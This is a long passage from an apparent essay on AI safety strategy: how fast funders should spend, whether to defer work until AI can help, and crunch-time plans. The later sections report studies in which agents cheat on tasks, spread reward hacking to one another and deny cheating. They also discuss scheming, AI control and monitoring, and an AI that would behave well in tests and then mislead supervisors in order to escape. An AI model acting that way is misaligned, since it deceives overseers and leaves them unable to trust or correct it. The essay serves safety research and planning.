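The harder the problem, the faster a funder should spend if AGI is likely to come soon, and the slower if it is likely to come late. With the model's numbers, a funder facing the hard problem needs about twelve times as much extra preparedness to reach even odds as one facing the easy problem. If the median is 2030, a funder facing the hard problem has no time to save and has to spend heavily at once to get anywhere near the steep part of the S-curve. If the median is 2050, modest spending now would hardly change the odds, so it is better to let the money grow and start building preparedness later. A funder facing the easy problem is already close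 to the steep part, so extra preparedness helps whenever AGI comes.

In the model, even a pessimist with short timelines should rarely save in the hope that AGI comes late. Doing so makes sense only when success is currently very unlikely, a few decades of preparation could raise the odds sharply, and influence either matters little or stays fairly easy to acquire.

The exact percentages are not very reliable. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent only about five minutes on some of them. When he varied nearly all of them at random, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Even the lowest of these rates was higher than what funders were spending at the time, at most 3%. The main model also assumes that savings grow smoothly, but more than half of the wealth behind its estimate of available money belonged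 to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks after the essay appeared.

### Knowing when AI is near

The table covers the case where AGI arrives without warning. Cook and Corlouer also tried a version with a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows exactly how much time is left. If the funder could then spend 10% of its money over six months, *utility* (the discounted chance of success) was 36% higher than with no alarm. If it could spend 20% over a year, utility was 56% higher. The alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it went off, probably because earlier research and influence make last-minute spending more productive.

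These two figures are less reliable than the spending rates. The model uses different exponents before and after the alarm, so the comparison depends on whether it counts money in dollars or in millions of dollars. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that funders need a plan for the last year and some way to recognise when it has begun. Real signs that arrival is near will be much less clear than an alarm.

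Better forecasts also help a funder spend more effectively. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares a short forecast, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. A funder who goes from near certainty in the medium forecast to near certainty in the short one, and changes its spending to match, gains about 40% in utility. Correcting the opposite error gains about 20%. The post's more detailed results reverse this order, with the largest gains coming from correcting mistaken confidence in short timelines when safety is hard.

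A funder gains almost nothing by shifting its credence between the two forecasts by less than 10 percentage points, or even from 40% to 60%. So a funder that already takes both forecasts seriously can ignore most revisions to published timelines. A funder that had dismissed early arrival before November's forecasts has much more reason to change its budget.

### The case for patience

*Patient philanthropy* means investing money to give away more later. If people in the future matter as much as people today, a donor's only reason to give now is that the money might do more good now. At a return of 5% a year, a fund grows more than elevenfold in 50 years.

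*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* applies this reasoning to AI and recommends much slower spending than Cook and Corlouer do. If the median arrival date is around 2050, recommended spending peaks at 3% a year. The paper recommends spending 5% a year for the first decade if the median is ten years away, and nothing for 50 years if it is a century away. These rates are low partly because the model gives value to money left over after a good outcome. An earlier draft gave leftover money no value and recommended spending a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything. The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly at any scale, so a patient funder loses nothing by starting late.

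Some people who expect transformative AI soon have made a newer argument for patience. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Davidson suggest that investments could grow 10 to 100 times as AI advances, and that philanthropists should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion. If AI could do the work that organisations now have to hire and train people for, returns to spending would diminish much more slowly, and a funder who waited might do better than one who spent steadily.

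Cook and Corlouer had guessed the opposite. They expected useful research after the fire alarm to depend on a few people inside a secure laboratory, so they set its exponent at 0.05, which means that doubling the money would buy only about 4% more research. MacAskill himself worries that philanthropy may depend on real-world lessons that have to be learned one after another, however much AI labour is available. Even during takeoff, there are reasons to spend early. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can divert computing power from its customers to safety research. In the model, doing this mostly near the start of takeoff cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with.

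Donors' values may also change while they wait. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that donors could guard against this by irrevocably giving their money to an independent foundation with fixed principles. MacAskill and Taylor also discuss handing over control in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026).

### What new money does to the argument

Much more money is coming. TNW, a technology news site, reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% a year would come to $37 billion, though most of it may go to causes other than AI safety. By comparison, four of the largest AI safety funders expected to give about $1.7 billion in 2026.

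If a tenth of the $370 billion is for AI safety, this year's $1.7 billion is 4.6% of that tenth. This is slightly below the lowest rate in Cook and Corlouer's table and far below what they recommended for a 2030 median. Including the older fortunes that fund most current grants would lower the rate further. The rate is low partly because many of the new donors can't yet sell their shares.

Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, argues that this wave of money is a reason to give sooner. A draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N recommends 30–50%, because many new donors will enter the field. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all funding. If the donor waits for that money to grow to $10 billion, other donors' AI shares will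 have grown tenfold too, and the $10 billion could be 1% of annual funding of $1 trillion.

The size of the investment return makes no difference here if everybody holds the same shares. What matters is how much larger total giving becomes at today's prices. Call that ratio n. If returns are logarithmic, a donation's value depends on the percentage it adds to the total, and waiting is worthwhile only if a 1% increase in funding will do more than n times as much good later as it does now. Carol N's figures make n equal to 50, which is a very demanding test. If a tenth of the $37 billion a year goes to AI safety, on top of present giving, then

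n = (1.7 + 3.7) / 1.7 ≈ 3.

Cheap and capable AI labour could plausibly pass that test. So the choice depends heavily on how many of the new donors will care about AI safety, which nobody knows yet.

Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, already reasons this way about global health. It is speeding up its grants there because it expects much more money to arrive later (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Early grants fund good opportunities now and create larger ones for future donors.

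MacAskill agrees that grants which help donors to give well later often look best of all. Carol N thinks ordinary grants do this too, because they start organisations and show funders what works. Coefficient Giving is also looking for people to found AI safety projects, through Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, and founders need time as well as money. Some opportunities also expire. Carol N's example is elections, since no amount of money in 2029 can affect who wins in 2028. (Carol N wrote the reply for Manifund, a platform that distributes grants and would benefit from faster giving.)

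A comment under the reply quotes a harsher critic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks money spent late will be nearly useless because humanity will either have lost already or be winning with plenty of funding. Carol N answers that MacAskill cares more about how good the future is if humanity survives. The distinction between takeover impact and trajectory impact therefore also matters for saving. Money meant to prevent a takeover has to be spent before one could happen, but money meant to improve the future afterwards can wait.

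A crash would hurt patient funders most. A commenter in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports that Claude put the chance of leading AI companies losing about 80% of their value or revenue within two years at 10%, and says they would have guessed higher. Several major funders are heavily invested in AI, so they would be rich if AI arrived soon and much poorer if progress stalled. Another commenter suggests that this loss may be fine because funding would matter less in a slump. Funding would be less urgent, but doctorates, foundational research and new organisations would become better investments just as the money for them ran out. A funder who wants to hedge against AI arriving late should sell some AI shares before a crash.

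### How influence and credibility decay

People also build up trust and spend it, as when an adviser asks a minister for an unpopular measure or issues a warning that may prove wrong. In an alternative version of their model, Cook and Corlouer treat trust, skills and people as one stock that grows, and that its owner can convert into direct work such as favours from developers and policymakers. The effects of direct work fade by about 40% a year. With a median arrival date of 2030, the owner converts 5–10% of the stock each year. With a median of 2040 or 2050, the owner converts at most about 3%.

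Influence also decays if nobody uses it. Its half-life in the model is 2.8 years, mainly because a funder's contacts may work at companies that fall behind. Of the influence someone has today, about 37% would remain in four years and only 5% by 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI. This decay is a reason to wait before buying influence, although its rising price is a reason to buy early. If savings earn 8.5% a year, waiting a year is better unless the price rises by more than about 39% in that time. The model's estimates imply that the price rose by only about 8% a year between 2017 and 2022.

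That calculation assumes a funder can buy influence in bulk at the last minute, which is mostly untrue. Returns to a year's spending diminish even faster for influence than for research, and people who already have influence find it easier to gain more. When research can't make up for a lack of influence, and influence is decaying or getting more expensive quickly, the best plan in the model is to spend heavily early, even with a median of 2050.

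The 2026 midterm elections showed that money alone guarantees little. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that started with more than $100 million from investors and an OpenAI founder to oppose AI regulation. By October the fund was in serious trouble and had reported no new donations for a quarter, while groups that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. The safety groups were asking for regulation, which voters wanted.

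Influence gained through expertise is slower to build but lasts longer. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Semafor that philanthropists can pay for technical experts before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire those experts.

Credibility depends on independence as well as on being right. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies and should let others lead. Whether or not Williams is right about the movement, donors who keep their wealth in AI shares while they wait to give make this criticism easier to make. A safety group that depends financially on the value of Anthropic or OpenAI will find it harder to persuade people that it can judge those companies fairly.

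### The cost of naming a year

A forecaster can quickly lose credibility by naming a year. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord points out that an academic may mean the year as a median, but most people treat it as the date after which they can complain if nothing has happened. He expects this to happen to *AI 2027*. A vast number of people heard of it, and many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction instead of an illustration. If the AI it describes doesn't arrive until 2035, he fears that governments will regard the whole subject as discredited, including the ideas of people who never named a year.

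His fear may prove wrong, since 2027 hasn't begun and the AI Futures Project's latest range for arrival before 2028 is 35–65%. Suppose that naming a year does good worth B if AI arrives by then, because people prepared, and harm worth L if it doesn't, because they stop listening. Naming the year is worthwhile if

q × B > (1 − q) × L,

where q is the chance of arrival by that year. At q = 50%, the benefit only has to exceed the harm. At 27%, which was Kokotajlo's estimate for 2028 earlier this year, it has to be 2.7 times as large. It might well be, because a memorable date reaches people who would never look at a probability distribution. The harm would probably also be smaller if AI were still improving quickly when the date passed than if progress had stalled.

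Forecasters can avoid much of the harm by stating the probability together with the year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead wrote in early 2025 that AI resembling a country of geniuses would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". If it hasn't come by then, he can't say that he gave later dates a substantial probability. It is harder to qualify a year in a title. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project's next scenario is called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Anyone who takes the years in the group's titles for forecasts could conclude that it had moved its date from 2027 to 2040, although its forecasts have since moved earlier.

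Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until events are already under way, when only crude emergency measures would be possible. Forecasters who stay silent until the evidence is clear would protect their records, but they would probably speak too late for anything better than those measures.

Advisers should therefore speak early, but give ranges and ask for policies that don't depend on one date. Officials can act on a forecast of a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, and five years without it wouldn't refute the forecast. Requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, for example, makes sense whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2040, so an adviser who asked for this would lose little credibility if 2028 passed without transformative AI.

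## Dividing safety work between now and the period when AI can help

Researchers can leave a problem for later and work on something else now, although they can't save their time the way a funder saves money. Leaving a problem for later makes sense if AI will soon be able to do the work. During takeoff, AI labour could be far more plentiful than human labour is today. It could also be better informed, because AIs would be studying the systems that pose the danger instead of their weaker predecessors.

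*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of drug discovery. If AI is about to make it much faster, someone who searches for new drugs by hand today can only affect the period before that happens, because AI's results will far exceed theirs afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that each year AI was becoming about ten times cheaper to run at a given level of ability, and the computing power for running it was growing 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI workers each year as the year before. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

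### What early work adds

Suppose that AI makes 1,000 safety researchers 20 times as productive for half a year, the last period in which their work can still affect the outcome. They produce

1,000 × 20 × 0.5 = 10,000 researcher-years.

If AI contributes 10,000 researcher-years of safety work, another 1,000 done beforehand would add a tenth to that. Those 1,000 researcher-years would take the whole technical field, at its 2025 size, more than a year and a half. Doubling the share of AI labour that people trust and give to safety would double AI's contribution. With logarithmic returns and a difficulty between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, the extra early work adds about 1 percentage point to the chance of success, and doubling the AI share adds 7.5 points.

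Safety work's present share of AI research compute is small enough to double. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports a 6% share, though the figure covers only a single week. If the 10,000 researcher-years came from a 6% share, raising it to 6.6% would achieve as much as the 1,000 researcher-years done beforehand.

The example therefore favours preparing for AI's help over doing work that AI could do later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting the data that AI will need, turning vague problems into well-defined questions, and building software that lets AI work on them. Quick access to new models and chips matters too. If AI labour grows 25-fold a year, it doubles about every two and a half months, so safety researchers who got new models and chips that much later than their colleagues would have only half as much AI labour.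 Developers can also prepare by reserving computing power for safety.

Many projects both prepare for AI's help and do work that AI could do later. Someone who spends 2027 running experiments on deceptive models may get results that AI could have produced in a week in 2028, but will also learn to recognise a bad experiment when AI proposes one.

The factor of 20 may be too high, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a guess that speeding up AI researchers' labour fivefold would only double the pace of AI progress. If safety research follows the same pattern, and the pattern holds at higher speeds, 20 times the labour gives only about 3.6 times the progress. The half-year then produces about 1,800 researcher-years, and another 1,000 beforehand adds more than half as much again.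 Doubling safety's share of computing power would still be better, since it would double both experiments and AI labour, but its advantage would be less than twofold instead of tenfold.

Some evidence counts against such a tight limit. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop research from accelerating further, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself). Theoretical safety research also needs few experiments, so AI might speed it up more.

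The half-year is also a guess. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the present acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. With the original factor of 20, a three-month period would yield 5,000 researcher-years, and doing 1,000 more beforehand would add a fifth. A three-year period would yield 60,000, and the same early work would add less than 2%. Deferring work is therefore most attractive if takeoff is gradual or if a pause lengthens this period.

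### How much research AI leads already

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In February the figure was under 1%. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

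OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for a full AI researcher and notes that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. People still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

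AI is improving at those judgements as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, when a researcher had to choose what to do next. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. It has improved faster at tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on a benchmark for reproducing research results, AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark 15 months later.

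But AI still falls short of a good employee on some ordinary work. *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists a November test in which Epoch gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Safety researchers can therefore already hand over many well-defined experiments, but should be slower to let AI choose the agenda. The 26% figure also covers AI research as a whole, much of which has a clear measure of success, such as a faster program or a higher score. Safety research often lacks one, so AI could come to lead most capabilities research while people still have to do much of the safety research.

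### Whether the first AI researchers can be trusted

AI can add a lot to safety research only if people can rely on its work, but making AI reliable is one of the goals of that research. Researchers hope to start with AI that people can still supervise and use it to make the next generation safe.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, sets out this strategy in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He wants developers to use AI labour to strengthen three "security factors": the ability to develop more capable AI safely, the ability to track and forecast its risks, and the ability to hold back development when safety requires it. Better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, but it can also strengthen the security factors. If the first of these feedback loops runs much faster than the second, developers will build AI they can't control before AI has helped them learn how to control it. So Carlsmith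 calls for the *differential* use of AI labour, deliberately directing more of it to safety. His sequel, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, looks more closely at using AI for alignment research.

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* treats capability as a single scale, with a "safety range" of levels that a developer can handle safely. A sceptical commenter accepted the single scale as a simplification but found the safety range more doubtful, because an AI's safety depends on much besides its capability. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to defer safety work until AI can help, because an AI could be excellent at writing code but poor at noticing a flaw in a safety argument, and two equally capable AIs could differ greatly in how honestly they report their results.

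Carlsmith conceded to a critic that if current methods can't automate sophisticated research, his assumptions might not hold for whatever methods replace them. That worry has weakened now that Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI is doing so much research. The critic's own objection is stronger now, because equally recent systems differ enormously in how often they cheat.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that, at the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

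Even a low rate of cheating matters when research builds on earlier research. Suppose a safety conclusion depends on 20 unchecked pieces of work, and an agent cheats on each one independently with probability c. The chance that all 20 are honest is (1 − c)²⁰.

| Model | Cheating rate | Chance that 20 pieces of work are all honest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 43% |
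| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Practically zero |

People would check some of the work, but checking takes scarce human time, and asking the agent whether it cheated is not a good substitute. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

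Agents can learn to cheat from one another, so having several do the same work may not be safer. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test. They could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Among agents running one of OpenAI's models, 7% of those working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

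At these two rates, extra agents might give little protection. If three agents worked independently, the chance that all three cheated would be 0.07³, or about 0.03%. If each saw the previous agent's accepted cheat, the chance would be 0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94, or about 6%, barely less than the 7% for one agent.

Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. When Vaid added an AI reviewer, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two warnings. People who use teams of agents for safety research should therefore hide rejected work from the other agents and have some agents check results without seeing what their teammates did.

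Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so rates in real research could be very different. It is also unclear how far the habit carries over to new work. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. But in networks of 256 agents where cheating had spread on one problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next.

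The choice of model mattered a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. But Gray Swan caught the same model cheating in 4.1% of runs, so a model that doesn't cheat in one setting may still cheat in another.

Deliberate sabotage would be much harder to detect than cheating for a score. An AI that wanted to escape human control would have good reason to behave well in tests like these and then mislead its supervisors about the few results that mattered most. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports Anthropic's warning that when AI builds its successors, occasional misalignment could become more common and harder to understand, until people can no longer control the systems.

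Human work done now is therefore partly insurance against AI's work being unusable. If the technical field keeps growing at 21% a year, it will have put in about 5,000 researcher-years by early 2028. With the same logarithmic returns as before, another 1,000 human researcher-years would add 0.7 percentage points to the chance of success if AI then contributed 10,000 usable researcher-years, but 2 points if AI's work was unusable. Doubling AI's contribution would add 5.5 points if its work was usable and nothing if it wasn't. If doubling AI's contribution cost the same as adding the 1,000 human researcher-years, it would be the better option as long as AI's work had more than about a 30% chance of being usable. Better ways of checking AI's work would raise that chance.

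### Steps that AI can't hurry

Some steps will take about as long as they do now, however much AI labour is available. If people would need T years for a project, and AI can do everything except a fraction f of it 20 times as fast, the project takes

T × (f + (1 − f)/20).

For a five-year project with f = 10%, AI's part takes less than three months, but the remaining tenth still takes six months, so the project misses a half-year deadline. If people can do that tenth beforehand, AI can finish the rest with three months to spare. Planners should therefore look for a project's slow steps and start them early, even when AI will do nearly everything else.

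MacAskill and Moorhouse think many of these steps involve people and institutions. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Leaders who remain in charge will rely partly on what they already know, and may not learn quickly enough once takeoff has begun. Leaders are also slow to replace, because political terms last years and changing a chief executive can take months or longer.

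Governments may also be slow to use AI's help when it comes. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that British and American officials doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. Changing purchasing rules, securing the systems and training staff could all take longer than the most important part of a takeoff.

### What can be left to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote partly to answer people who think that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for. On that view, misaligned superintelligence would take over and make all other preparation pointless, while aligned superintelligence could solve the remaining problems itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait, but think people should start now if at least one of these conditions holds:

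- The problem will arise before there is superintelligence that can help with it.
- An opportunity to solve it will close before then.
- Early work would bring AI's help forward, get decision-makers to use it, or give more people access to it without adding other serious risks.

A coup, for example, could come too early for AI to help prevent it. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. Superintelligence couldn't then be expected to restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of an AI takeover, since it would be easier for AI to help powerful people seize control than to seize it alone.

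Opportunities to shape rules can close early because the first rules tend to last. Governments are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement had been in force, almost unchanged, for nearly 60 years.

Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The US and China could each promise to share power and resources if they reach superintelligence first. Both could gain, because a guaranteed 20% share is worth more to most governments than a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it would have little reason to give up part of what it already holds. Similarly, almost everyone within a country would now support rules that prevent one person from seizing the government, but people who come to expect that much power will resist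 them.

By contrast, MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that shapes human preferences, both of which will probably come late in an intelligence explosion. They would still like a few people to learn about both subjects, in case either affects more urgent problems.

The test is harder to apply to alignment research, because people need much of it before they can consult an aligned superintelligence. They can leave some of it to less capable AI, but only where they can check the results. Explaining what each neuron in a large network does, for example, is a good candidate because it involves a huge number of similar tasks. People should first work out how to recognise a correct explanation, or they won't know which of the AI's explanations to believe.

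## Preparing for the last period before transformative AI

If AI will soon do much of the research, and if dangerous systems are easiest to study once they exist, most of the useful safety work may happen during crunch time. In a 2021 essay, Eli Tyre took this possibility seriously and concluded that earlier effort should mainly equip the people who will do that work. (He wrote "final crunch time", because others were already using "crunch time" for the whole century.)

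### What Tyre wanted people to prepare

One of Tyre's concerns was that safety researchers would need access to the newest systems, and that developers would need to be ready to use their findings. In 2021 most alignment research was theoretical, partly because no AI was capable enough to misbehave in ways worth studying. Researchers can now study models that cheat and hide it, so access is much more useful.

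Tyre also expected new AI research tools to appear perhaps once a month or faster. He suggested that some people work full-time on turning them into practical workflows and teaching these to researchers. This advice remains sound, since a team that takes three months to adopt a new model may now finish just as a better one comes out.

He also advised researchers to practise noticing dead ends early, and to learn in advance the fields they might need, from machine learning to computer security and geopolitics. He suggested they might spend a week or a month each year working without regard to cost, to find out which expensive kinds of help are worth buying in an emergency. They should also find out how much rest lets them achieve the most, because people who think everything is at stake will be tempted to work until they do more harm than good. Most of this advice still makes sense, though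 the reason for learning a field in advance has changed. AI can supply much of the knowledge, but someone has to know the field well enough to notice when the AI is wrong.

The last item was steadiness, the ability to make good decisions in a frightening situation. Tyre wasn't sure how to train it. One reader suggested "fire drills", in which a group spends a day or a week acting as if a company had just announced a breakthrough. Another asked who would declare that crunch time had begun, and warned that people could waste much of that period arguing about whether it had. If AI makes safety research ten times as fast for eight months, that period produces as much as almost seven years of ordinary research, so each month spent arguing loses ten months of ordinary research.

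It is still unsafe to leave the research itself until the last period. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* points out that researchers will know more about AI by then, but will also be under severe time pressure, because if they don't deploy AGI, others may.

### Hobbhahn's plan for a company in a hurry

*What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), by Marius Hobbhahn, describes an imaginary company that is convinced it will build AGI, meaning AI that can replace its top researchers, by 2027. The company will follow Hobbhahn's advice as long as this doesn't delay it by more than three months. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which studies *scheming*, when an AI secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend.

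He assumed no breakthroughs in safety research and no major new laws, so the company would have to rely on better versions of existing methods. At a minimum, it would have to stop outsiders from stealing its research secrets or its *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and stop the model itself from escaping. It would also have to ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research was not scheming successfully. The company could then use that AI to do a century's worth of safety research in less than a year.

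Hobbhahn sorted the measures into two layers. The first contains what he thought any acceptable plan must include:

- Keep the AI's written reasoning readable and honest, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary use.
- Monitor what models think and do, especially when they work inside the company.
- Contain models so that they can't do serious harm even if they are scheming (an approach called *AI control*).
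- Learn how scheming develops and decide in advance how to respond to it.
- Test the models' abilities and behaviour, and test the safeguards too.
- Improve physical and computer security.

The second layer contains better alignment training, continued basic research, openness about the company's safety plans, and a culture that puts safety first. It also includes a tentative idea, well suited to the last period before transformative AI, that researchers might write a hundred project proposals for AI to carry out later instead of running experiments themselves.

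The plan depends heavily on whether people can read and trust a model's reasoning. If they can, monitoring is the main defence and containment is the backup; otherwise, containment has to be the main defence. Hobbhahn admits that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might also refuse to make sacrifices to keep reasoning readable.

He also wants evidence that the safeguards fail in different situations. Two monitors that each miss one harmful act in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always miss the same acts.

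### Clymer's case for preparation

Later that month, Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) set out a plan for Magma, an imaginary careful developer that is close to the frontier and expects to automate AI research within three years. Clymer thought Magma's priorities should change once AI made its software research about three times as fast as with 2024 systems. Before then, models would probably pose little risk of an extreme catastrophe, so Magma should spend most of its safety resources on preparing for later models.

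Clymer ranked possible preparations by how much they improved safety relative to the resources they required, whether other developers could use them, and how much they benefited from an early start. He put raising awareness first, and said Magma should publish its evidence of misalignment and explain plainly how dangerous superhuman AI could be, which he thought no AI company was doing.

Magma would next prepare to use AI for safety research. It would need reliable records of what the AIs did, and better ways to supervise them and to judge whether their results made AI safer. Clymer feared that if powerful AI help arrived suddenly, developers would waste much of it because so few people had thought about how to evaluate the work.

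The third priority was security strong enough to resist the most capable states. Some of this work has long lead times, such as building protections into AI chips and securing their supply chain. Government agencies would also have to test the defences, since they have years of experience breaking into companies. Clymer warned that the political will for such strict security might appear less than two years before AI became extremely dangerous, so he wanted research on how to add this security quickly. Using AI to defend the world against dangerous AI ranked lower, because it would need systems about as strong as the attacking ones, and such systems don't exist yet.

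Clymer's most disputable advice is that until the threefold point, Magma should develop more capable AI almost as fast as it can, giving up no more than about 5% of its speed for safety. He argued that better models would bring Magma money, influence and more relevant safety research, while slowing down on its own probably wouldn't slow its rivals. But every leading company can see itself as Magma, and if several follow this advice, they will all have less time to prepare.

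The threefold point may already have passed. Clymer guessed that it would correspond to AI progress about 1.5 times as fast overall, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was about 2. The figures have different baselines, and METR's range starts at 1.3, so this isn't certain. After that point, Clymer thought a developer should choose a long pause agreed with its rivals whenever one is plausible. Otherwise, a leading company should work towards handing its research over to AI it can trust, and one that is about to be decisively overtaken should stop competing and put its resources into safety and advocacy. He held the last two rules only weakly.

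### A plan with governments in it

An early reply to Hobbhahn accepted that governments might not react in time, but objected that his plan leaves out most of the work that could make them react, or react well. The reply suggested a different plan for short timelines:

- Demonstrate dangerous capabilities to officials.
- Choose people to explain misalignment to senior policymakers, and have them practise.
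- Decide what the other companies should do if one of them gets far ahead.
- Help governments detect emergencies and respond to them.
- Draft proposals for governments that suddenly become worried, including international projects and ways to verify that developers follow the rules.

Governments can change quickly after a shock, as when the US passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001. This counts against the obvious view that the US government is very unlikely to get involved in the short time before transformative AI.

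The objection is strong because even Hobbhahn's technical plan needs governments. He asked for at least the fourth of five security levels, but another reader noted that this wouldn't stop the most capable states, and that companies probably couldn't reach the fifth alone in two or three years. The objection applies less to Clymer's plan, because it includes public warnings and government help with security.

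The AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* describes a well-prepared world. As AI took over AI research, government agencies would regularly interview AI companies' top researchers, and the companies would hold back new systems unless they could make a strong case that the systems were safe. The group's later *Plan A*, which Kokotajlo explains in an interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), would replace the AI race with about a decade of slower, more transparent development, something no single company could bring about.

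### Cotra's account of crunch time

In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026, Ajeya Cotra said she expects that once AI automates AI research, vastly superhuman AI could follow in about 12 months unless people slow it down. During that time, she wants developers to move as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protecting people. AI could work on aligning its successors, repairing vulnerable software, defending against engineered diseases, and helping people reason and negotiate.

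OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI to make later AI safe. Cotra thinks that if this plan fails, the most likely reason is that the companies didn't put enough effort into it. None had promised to devote a particular share of its AI labour to safety, and all of them would be under great pressure from competitors. A company with AI equal to 100,000 very capable people might assign only 100 of them to safety, or 0.1%. Because large companies are bad at sudden changes, Cotra wants the share to rise steadily beforehand. Anthropic estimated that 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week in July 2026, which is much better than 0.1% but still far from a large-scale shift to safety work.

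The plan also requires AI to acquire useful abilities in time. AI might become excellent at AI research while remaining poor at philosophy, policy or running a large project, where it takes much longer to tell whether something has worked. Cotra suggests that people specialise now in whatever AI will be worst at, and start early on slow physical work such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment. AI that is good at AI research could also help improve some of its own weaker skills.

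Funders would have to change as well. When Cotra worked at Coefficient Giving, more than 80% of its grant money paid for salaries, and a proposal usually started with a junior employee and passed through several layers of approval. That process wouldn't suit a sudden decision to spend a billion dollars on AI labour. The leading company might also keep its best models to itself, or charge too much for them. Cotra suggests funders could protect themselves against high prices by owning AI chips or shares in companies that make them, though funders would then depend more on the AI industry.

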